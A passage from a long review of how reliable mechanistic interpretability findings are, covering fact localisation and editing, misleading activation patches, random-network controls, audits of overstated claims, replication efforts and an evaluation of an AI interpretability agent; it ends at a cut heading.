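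The case of facts in language models differs from those above because the original researchers did intervene. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in a sentence and then restores one original activation at a time. On average, restoring the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the name did most to recover the right answer. They concluded that these layers hold the association between a subject and its properties. They then built ROME, a method that changes the weights of one such layer to make the model give a new answer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts are stored.

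In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works best where the model stores a fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers. One edit, for example, was meant to make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If editing works best where the fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect.

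Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did not predict how well edits would work. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in the model they tested, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

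Causal tracing predicted editing success poorly, partly because ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation to predict. ROME's average score, where 100% means the model is certain of the new answer, was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Successful editing at one layer is also poor evidence that the fact was stored there, because the edit would probably have succeeded at another layer too.

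Hase and colleagues looked for a type of edit where tracing would be more useful. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the name. This last edit is the closest match to what tracing does. Tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation in edit success. The main result also held for another dataset, for GPT-2 XL and for several other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. It covers short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

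The result of the intervention itself still holds. Restoring certain activations does bring back the answer, so they carry information about the fact. Tracing also helped show that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where information passes through the network is a different problem from finding where a change in the weights would alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so.

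### How a patch can work through an unused pathway

Why would an edit work in a layer that does not hold the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a mechanism that could explain it while studying a more precise form of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces the whole activation of a component. A researcher who is looking for a single feature may instead replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction:

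patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

Here v is a direction of length 1, h_B is the activation on input B, which the model is processing, and p_A and p_B are the positions of the two inputs' activations along v. If the output changes as though the model had received input A, the researcher may conclude that the model represents the difference between the inputs along v.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is

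0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is therefore always x, and all the useful information travels through h₃. The number h₁ is disconnected because it changes with the input but does not affect the output. The number h₂ is dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Suppose the network receives 1, and a researcher patches from a run on 5 along the direction that gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂. The patch happens in these steps:

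1. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the current run and (5, 0, 5) in the other one.
2. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by nothing in h₂. Along the combined direction they therefore differ, but only because of the disconnected number.
3. The patch makes up this difference by moving along the combined direction, which adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

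The network now behaves as though its input were 5, although h₃, which it normally relies on, still holds 1. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have changed nothing, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is zero in both runs. Patching the combined direction takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes it into h₂, which feeds the output. This pathway is never active in normal operation.

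Real MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Activations can still vary along those dimensions between inputs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect-object task. They studied the MLP in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which receive the signal. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction in the MLP that carries the position signal, and patched it between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the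 right name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Direction in the MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers. There, the patch worked almost as well without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation had a similar effect. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the search can find such a direction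 without using anything the layer has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed mathematically that a ROME edit closely resembles a patch along a single direction, and confirmed this in layers 20 to 35. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by creating a pathway through the layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact, which would explain the result of Hase and colleagues. A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in that layer, though this is not a defect for someone who only wants the model to give a different answer.

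### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (not the Wu and colleagues who studied group operations) had developed the search method, and they disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that the phenomenon is common but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information. They argue that activations in a real network will usually vary along some directions that later components ignore, so we should expect a genuine representation to have a disconnected part too.

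Wu, Geiger and colleagues show this with the same three-number network. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the direction the network really uses. But h₃ also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ and lowering h₂ by the right amounts leaves the output unchanged. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed this part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8 instead of 5. A test that compares the effect with and without the disconnected part would therefore reject the correct direction.

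The figure of 1.8 depends on whether the direction is rescaled before patching. The direction that remains after the removal is shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction that combines h₁ and h₂. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. So neither version of the test can identify the misleading direction in this small network, which supports the reply's criticism of the test.

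The two groups also disagree about whether the search found anything in GPT-2 small. Patching the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues take this low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time and their own studies of other tasks often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for one component among several that carry the same signal. Patching one component may consistently remove about half of the model's preference for the correct name without ever changing the answer, but patching three such components together would change it.

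Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the real model, where replacing the layer's whole activation did not shift the answer toward the wrong name. This is hard to explain if the layer normally delivers the position signal. They concede that the layer could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts a direction like the patched one in every MLP layer between two communicating components. Both groups could accept that the patch shows what the network can be made to do, but they disagree about whether that counts as a finding about how it computes.

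Makelov and colleagues still accept patching along directions, but they recommend doing it in the residual stream, because information cannot bypass a patch there, and checking the result with further experiments. For example, in their own successful case they showed that the S-inhibition heads write to the direction they had found.

### Methods that find structure in random networks

The random MLP weights in that experiment suggest a more general check, which is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method explains it as readily as a trained one, the method may not be detecting what training produced.

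*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized, and the map mainly resembled the edges in the image. Others, including plain gradients, produced clearly different maps and so passed the test. The results counted against particular methods, and against judging a map by whether it looks sensible.

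Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did something similar for sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of trained language models and of models with random weights, then used an automatic procedure to describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores were similar for both. A random transformer still receives real text, and its activations depend on the words in that text, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words and are easy to describe. A good average score therefore does not show that the features are products of training, let alone that the model uses them.

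*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a general problem behind such cases. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis but deliberately left out the correction for the number of points tested, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. If one tests 100,000 points and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each, about 100 will seem active by chance.

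Neuroscientists could fix this error with a standard statistical correction. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem because the evidence often fits more than one explanation. Causal tracing, for example, can show how much restoring a given activation changes the output, but not that the mechanism is located there. A researcher with more possible explanations to choose from is also more likely to find one that fits by chance.

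They propose a simple test as a minimum. Researchers should apply the same method to many randomised versions of the network and count how often a random version scores at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the result. Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT with 20 random copies. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the trained model was not significantly different from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, and the differences were much smaller than those from guessing.

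With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained model has to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. This may partly explain the result for film reviews, since the trained model's advantage over the copies did grow in the later layers.

Méloux and colleagues describe the test as a very low bar. They also make the more ambitious proposal that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. They would then report how many different explanations do about equally well, much as a clinical trial reports a range for the size of an effect. If many do, the evidence does not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues have not yet shown that this framework works for a complicated claim such as a circuit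 in a language model.

### What a random network can reveal

When a method finds structure in a network with random weights, its score alone is not evidence that training produced the structure. The structure may still be real. A probe that reads sentiment from a copy of BERT with random weights is probably using real information, since the copy still passes on which words the review contains. The probe's accuracy would be misleading only if someone took it to show that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment.

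The result also does not refute what the method finds in trained networks. An autoencoder may find simple features for single words in both the trained and random networks but features for abstract ideas only in the trained one, and an average score could hide the difference. The random network then serves as a baseline for measuring how much the trained network adds.

Randomised controls test different things depending on what researchers randomise. Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels and kept the network, which measures what a probe can memorise. Méloux and colleagues randomised all of BERT's weights in some experiments. For a probe that predicts the location of places from their names, they instead kept the embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone already contained some geographical information, and the trained layers clearly outperformed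 the random ones only toward the end of the model. If they had randomised the embeddings too, they could not have told how much the later layers contribute.

Passing the test does not establish a causal claim either, because the trained network might still not use the property. BERT's last layer, for example, apparently does not use information about where a phrase starts. When the evidence already comes from an intervention, as in subspace patching, it is more useful to compare the altered network with its normal operation.

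| Claim | Rung of the evidence | Later test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model has learned a grammatical property, because a probe can predict it | Association | Random tags: a probe with a large hidden layer got 92.8% right, against 97.3% for real tags | The property can be read off the activations, most convincingly with a small or linear probe |
| The model uses what the probe finds | Association | Deletion of the property: no loss for phrase starts, a large loss for parts of speech | It holds for some properties, at the layer tested |
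| A written description captures what a neuron does | Association | New texts and interventions: many errors and little or no causal effect | Descriptions partly predict which texts activate a neuron |
| A fact is in the layer that causal tracing picks out, as successful editing confirms | Intervention | Comparison for 652 facts: tracing added 0.1 points to the 94.7% of variation that the choice of layer explained | The restored activations carry information about the fact |
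| A direction that changes the answer when patched is the one the model uses | Intervention | Removal of the disconnected part: in an MLP layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% | The direction can change the answer, and some directions in the residual stream pass the test |
| A saliency map shows what a classifier has learned to look for | Depends on the method; a plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the image | Random weights: some methods gave almost the same map | Methods whose maps change with the weights pass this minimum test |
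| Features that are easy to describe show what a language model has learned | Association | Random weights: descriptions scored about as well | The features describe regularities in the activations, which may come from the text |

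## How common is overstatement, and does it mean the field is failing?

Follow-up tests narrowed the claims about probes, stored facts and patched directions. Nobody has run such tests on interpretability papers in general, so these well-known cases cannot show how often a typical claim goes beyond its evidence. In 2026, two groups studied this question by reading papers and comparing the claims with what the methods can establish.

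### How often the wording goes further than the method

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and ranked the method and the wording of each on Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Probing counts as association, while ablation and activation patching count as intervention. For the wording, they read "predicts" as association and "mediates" as intervention, but "encodes", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording ranks above its method. Under this scheme, if a researcher trains a probe for verb tense and writes that the model "encodes" tense, the wording ranks two rungs above the method.

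Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The small sample leaves an uncertainty range of about 44% to 63%. Of these 99 claims, 76 were one rung too high, typically because authors described a patching result as a mechanism. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the lack of space in abstracts does not explain the gaps.

| Type of paper | Number of papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
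|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied or production work | 7 | 35% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |

Circuit papers have the highest rate of overstatement, which is consistent with how easy it is to mistake one sufficient circuit for the only one. The smaller groups contain so few papers that a single unusual one could change the average a lot. The low rate for applied work is partly due to the scoring. Someone who reports how well a monitoring system performs has little reason to write "encodes" or "computes", so there is less to mark as too strong.

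The 53.5% rate depends heavily on the interpretation of a few words. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the 12 gaps that rested only on conventions, such as using "the circuit" as a name, the rate fell to 47.0%. They are also inconsistent about "encodes". They score it as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim that needs only evidence of association. By the checklist's standard, a paper that uses "encodes" on the strength of a probe alone has no gap. They acknowledge that researchers often use the word to mean only that a probe can read something off the activations.

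Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims with some human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, scored the same claims from identical instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), and was 41.9% when Opus 4.5 rescored them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. Only the first met the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Fewer than half of the claims got the same answer from all seven models on whether a gap existed. Even this level of agreement may overstate how reliable the scores are, because the models learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes.

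Despite these problems, the results still support a rough conclusion that strong wording is common. Even the most lenient model flagged a third of the claims. Joshi and colleagues say they measured what a reader could take away from the wording, and warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

### How often authors state what their causal claims assume

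In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state their identifying assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a measurement supports a causal claim. For example, someone who patches an activation and credits the patched component with the behaviour assumes that the patch has not opened a pathway the network normally leaves unused. Economists usually state such conditions early in a paper when they claim that a policy caused an outcome.

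They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network's internal steps to those of a simpler algorithm). One person scored all of them. None had a section on identifying assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In five papers, the authors used a good score on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and in three more they partly did so. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were written to expose this kind of failure.

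A second audit, in which two people scored 30 papers, also found no dedicated section. This is almost no evidence that the papers lack one, because the scorers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The scorers also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions.

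The audit of full papers is more informative, but it can be harsh. Lin and Liu say that the indirect-object paper has no test that could have counted against its causal claim, and that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch parallel circuits. They did not anticipate the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues later found. A dedicated section might have prompted them to look, but its absence is better evidence that the field had no convention of including one than that they were careless.

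### Strong wording and later narrowing

Neither audit tracked its claims over time, so neither rate measures how many were later narrowed. A paper can overstate a solid result. For example, Joshi and colleagues discuss an unnamed paper that describes its analysis as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. Under their scheme this wording is too strong, but several groups have independently replicated the findings.

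A carefully worded claim can still be narrowed later. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence on induction heads preliminary, but the broader claim readers took from it has lost support. An audit of the paper's wording would have found little to object to.

Joshi and colleagues recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, and their analysis script includes a comparison of wording with replication. However, they disabled that part of the script, and the appendix on the pilot study gives no replication rate. It is therefore still unclear whether strongly worded claims fail more often than modest ones.

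### Has anyone measured how often claims shrink?

No one has measured how often interpretability claims are later narrowed. Lists of famous narrowed claims can't provide a rate, because the people who compile them look for such claims and don't count the rest. To measure a rate, researchers would have to draw claims at random, write down what each one asserts before testing it, and repeat the original experiments. They would also have to test other prompts, other models and rival explanations, and report every result, including the uninteresting ones. In psychology, Transparent Replications selects recent papers at random from leading journals so that its results reflect the current state of the field.

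AI safety research, which includes much of interpretability, is only starting to replicate its results systematically. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of the replication group Second Look Research writes that there had been no systematic effort to verify empirical safety papers. The group's criteria for choosing papers include how much a paper shapes debate, how much other research depends on it, and whether it seems unlikely to replicate. These criteria make sense for a small budget, but a sample chosen partly for apparent weakness would overestimate how often the field's papers fail to replicate.

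The founder nevertheless expects most replications to find that everything works, with at most a couple of very minor issues. The founder thinks influential papers are rarely simply wrong, and that the usual problem is a true but incomplete result. In other words, the founder is predicting that claims will be narrowed far more often than refuted. This fits the famous cases, but the founder had yet to run most of the replications when making the prediction.

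A 2026 post on rerunning safety papers with each new model reports that members of Second Look Research later replicated several influential papers in a summer fellowship and reran some of them on newer models. They found, for instance, that Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5. They also ran into incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers. The group says its list of replicated papers is still small, and the post gives no overall success rate. The post's examples are about model behavior, so even a success rate for them would be weak evidence about circuits or features.

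A rate would also need a rule for partial success. A commenter on *zroe1's Shortform*, a thread about replicating safety work, observed that many papers "only sort of replicate" and that whether this is a problem depends on what the paper claimed. Work on introspection in language models, for example, is hard to score. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that models can sometimes detect and name a concept injected into their activations as a vector. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with only 8 billion parameters. It succeeded 20% of the time, the same rate Anthropic had reported, but its performance collapsed on closely related tasks, such as picking the concept from a list.

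*Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials of the same kind of test on a model about fifty times as large. Its author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains its models. That explanation fits badly with the success of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which Anthropic did not train, so a difference between the two procedures may explain the conflicting results. A scorer could record the original finding as replicated, narrowed or failed, depending on which experiment counts.

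### Why famous claims should shrink more often

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish 1,000 claims and overstate 300 of them. Overstated claims tend to sound more striking, so suppose 10% of them become famous, compared with 4% of the accurate ones. Then 30 overstated claims and 28 accurate ones become famous. Other groups retest 80% of the famous claims and 10% of the rest, and every retest of an overstated claim reveals the overstatement.

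| | Famous claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 58 | 942 |
| Overstated | 30 (52%) | 270 (29%) |
| Exposed by a retest | 24 (41%) | 27 (3%) |

In this example, famous claims are overstated more often than the others, but less than twice as often. They are publicly narrowed about 14 times as often, because most of the overstated claims among the others are never tested. Judging the field by its famous claims would therefore overestimate how common overstatement is, and counting the 51 known corrections across all 1,000 claims would greatly underestimate it.

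Results from psychology fit the idea that prominence offers little protection against overstatement. Grens, in *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*, reported on an attempt to repeat 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Researchers reached the original conclusion 62% of the time, and the effects in those cases were smaller on average than in the original studies. Some shrinkage would be expected even if nobody had made an error, because a striking result is more likely to have benefited from luck, and a repeat will usually have less of it. The project did not include less prominent papers, so it can't show that prominent ones do worse.

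Overstatement is also more likely in interpretability because finding one explanation that works takes less effort than ruling out the others. One search can turn up a sufficient circuit, but the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from the model's 144. Nobody would test them all, and a good argument could rule out most of them together, but ruling out the alternatives still takes more work than finding one circuit. A group can publish once it has one explanation that works, and the longer search for others usually happens only if the claim becomes important enough for someone to do it.

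Famous work may also get more scrutiny before it appears, which would have the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues write that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks, citing the modular addition paper by Nanda and colleagues as an example. The measurements in that paper held up well, although its account of the algorithm narrowed. Good internal checks probably make refutation rarer but do less to prevent overstated claims about uniqueness or scope.

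### The case that interpretability has failed

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues from past results that the field is failing. Its examples include saliency maps, descriptions of BERT neurons, the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders. The author concludes that new findings have regularly caused excitement but none have "stood the test of time", and that the practical returns have been close to nothing.

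The author also explains why we should expect this. Large networks, like the weather, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. Any explanation short enough for people to follow must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

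Some results support this, such as the many overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for addition. The indirect-object circuit also loses detail, as the author predicts, since it matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some findings have lasted, so the claim that none has is too strong. Several groups have confirmed that small transformers add by combining waves, and Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of the indirect-object procedure in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The saliency example also covers less than the article implies, since some methods failed the test with random weights but plain gradients passed. These results have held up scientifically, but a critic can fairly answer that nobody has made a model safer by knowing how a toy network adds.

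The article recommends representation engineering instead, in which researchers work with patterns across many neurons and use them to steer a model. The author has helped develop it and reports using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. But the well-known refusal direction is a pattern of this kind, and the claim that it was the only refusal direction was narrowed, just as circuit claims were. The narrowing of past claims therefore gives no reason to prefer either approach, and the argument for representation engineering has to rest on its usefulness.

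Another critic made predictions in advance, which guards against remembering only the disappointments. In *EIS XIII*, the critic scored ten predictions about what Anthropic's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. The score was the number of predictions that came true minus the number expected from the probabilities the critic had given them. Three came true against an expected 3.74, for a score of −0.74, so the paper fell short of a sceptic's expectations by less than one result. The critic still thought it part of a pattern of high-profile work that underdelivers.

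### How much would an explanation have to explain?

Some of the disagreement about whether the field is failing is about what standard to apply. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from around the end of 2023, the participants discuss how to score the claim that a head performs induction. One way is to replace the head's output with its average, then replace the head with a short program that does only strict induction, and measure how much of the lost performance the program recovers. Suppose the model's error is 3.0 when intact, 3.5 with the average, and 3.4 with the program. The program recovers 0.1 of the 0.5 lost, or 20%. The participants guessed that the real figure for induction heads would be 10 to 20%, and one of them cited earlier experiments that supported that guess.

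A sceptical participant argued that even a high score could mean little. On a scale from a model with its parts ablated to GPT-4, GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to the top. An explanation could therefore score well while covering only what GPT-2 small could do and leaving out every ability that might make GPT-4 dangerous. The sceptic thought a score of around 99% was necessary.

Another participant doubted that anyone could reach 99%, because models are probably made of many dull rules that interact in messy ways. They thought that explaining an important part of a behaviour could be enough, and that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places. On this view, induction heads are encouraging because they show that networks contain some structure people can recognise.

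The indirect-object circuit's 87% score looks good by one of these standards and poor by the other. Replication can't settle which standard applies, because that depends on the use. Predicting which sentences will confuse the model requires much less of the circuit than certifying that the model has no hidden route to some harmful behaviour.

### Is narrowing just how science works?

The same record can also be read as a sign that the field is working as it should. Researchers propose an explanation, others test it, and a more accurate one replaces it. Lan and colleagues take a mild form of this view, saying that they are not criticising how the community works and that a new field benefits from a period without fixed rules.

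Some corrections came quickly, which is evidence that the field is not failing. The Pizza algorithm appeared in the same year as the Clock, and a third group reconciled the two accounts of group operations a year after the first appeared. People who made a claim often helped narrow related ones. Neel Nanda led the modular addition paper and later co-wrote the work on misleading patches and the study showing that a sparse autoencoder's features depend on its size. Chughtai proposed one of the accounts of group operations and then helped show how fragile faithfulness scores are.

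Less reassuringly, lessons have spread slowly from one method to another. Researchers tested saliency methods on random weights in 2018, but the corresponding check on sparse autoencoders for language models appeared in 2025, two years after that method became prominent. Control tasks for probes date from 2019, but a general proposal to compare explanations with random networks came only in 2025. Lin and Liu complain that the field treats each failure as a hazard of one method and seldom asks what unstated assumption caused it. Some later reviews also repeat the original claims without the corrections, so not every reader learns of them.

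### Judging interpretability by its uses

According to the AI Frontiers article, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after finding that the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should pick measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to a real goal, and judge methods by performance on those tasks rather than by internal scores such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

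Fact editing supports this position, since ROME changes a model's answers whether or not the claim about where facts are stored is right. Pragmatic work may also lead to less overstatement. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers for their careful language: an evaluation of sparse autoencoders against baselines and a report on probes in a production system.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task is informative only if it would carry over to the real goal, which again depends on whether the method has found something stable. They cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers built on autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. Similarly, the Chinchilla heads worked well for answers labelled A to D but much less well for other letters.

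A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test explanations on more varied tasks, which is easier than proving that an explanation is unique. This works when researchers can foresee and build the new conditions. It helps less when a model may behave differently in situations nobody has tested, which is the case many people wanted explanations for.

### Who would do the checking?

In response to this record, Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a public platform, where researchers could attach replications, negative results and objections to a paper at any time. They expect common practices to emerge there and grow into guidelines, much as biologists came to agree on the minimum that a report of a gene-activity experiment must include. They also want tools that trace which claims depend on which evidence. They note that much of this checking already happens, but in chat servers,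 forum posts and private messages, where others can't find it.

The platform that Lan and colleagues propose would help most when a correction exists but few people know about it. For example, a reader who looked up the Clock algorithm would also see the Pizza algorithm. The platform would have done less to produce the corrections. Wu and colleagues ended the dispute over group operations by developing and testing a new account, which takes far more work than writing a comment. Lan and colleagues also concede that the platform would be of little use unless people take part.

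In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of Second Look Research calls it unrealistic to expect outsiders to engage with a paper closely enough to confirm it or find its limits. Even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing, the post says, so the group hires people to do the work. A reader asked for an example from the past five years of an important safety paper whose flaws went unnoticed long enough to waste other people's research. The founder offered an older example, on adversarial training, which its own authors had already corrected. Without a measure of how often claims are narrowed, neither of them could say how much wasted research a dedicated team would prevent.

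## How reliable are interpretability findings produced by AI agents?

Researchers have begun to hand some replication and original research to AI research agents, which are language-model systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results with little human help. These agents can produce explanations much faster than people can check them.

### An agent against human experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), a group from the Technion, MIT and other universities tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it circuits that people had already found and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent had 20 example prompts and a few standard tools, which let it see where a head attends, patch activations from one prompt into another, and use the logit lens, which shows the words that a component's output makes more likely.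 In each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, until it settled on a short description of the component. Claude then grouped the components by function without running any new experiments.

The six circuits came from published studies. Two perform the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete a range of years, complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object, and track which box contains which item. A separate model, GPT-5, scored the agent by matching each of its descriptions to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. Getting a match is easier than giving a correct explanation. For example, the human account of the circuit for years has only two groups of components, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time.

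The group compared the agent with a simpler baseline, in which Claude was given the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked to explain each component in one go. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component but scored about the same as the baseline. Both came fairly close to the human accounts, but neither matched them consistently.

The group still considers the agent's extra experiments an advantage because they can expose a wrong hypothesis. For example, the agent checked whether a head that handles people's names also responds to a sentence about a company and its client. The scores are based only on the final description, so they don't reflect such checks.

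One of the agent's descriptions resembles the overstatements in human papers. The agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit. It concluded that the head identifies the person in the sentence who is not acting, and said this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". In human researchers' account of the circuit, other heads direct head 9.9's attention to the right name. The agent examined each head separately, which may be why it attributed to one head a task that several perform together.

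### How much the results vary between runs

The group also devised a score that does not depend on human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so they swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change as the distance between the two. They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are, on average, closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

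For each circuit, the researchers ran the analysis three times and ran the grouping five times for each analysis. In the table, the figure after ± is the spread across runs, and the best run is in brackets. The table omits the circuit for years because some of its components are not attention heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent | One-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 (0.12) | −0.08 ± 0.13 (0.21) |
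| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 (0.15) | 0.00 ± 0.08 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 (0.30) | 0.00 ± 0.10 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 (0.05) | 0.02 ± 0.05 (0.06) |
| Items in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 (−0.09) | −0.09 ± 0.02 (−0.08) |

On acronyms, the agent's average grouping was worse than the human one, but its best grouping scored almost twice as high. Someone who ran the agent once could therefore conclude either that it beats the experts or that it does little better than guessing. The human groups are also an imperfect standard. For coloured objects they scored only 0.02, so by this measure heads in the same group are hardly more alike than heads in different groups.

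### Did the agent work out the answer or remember it?

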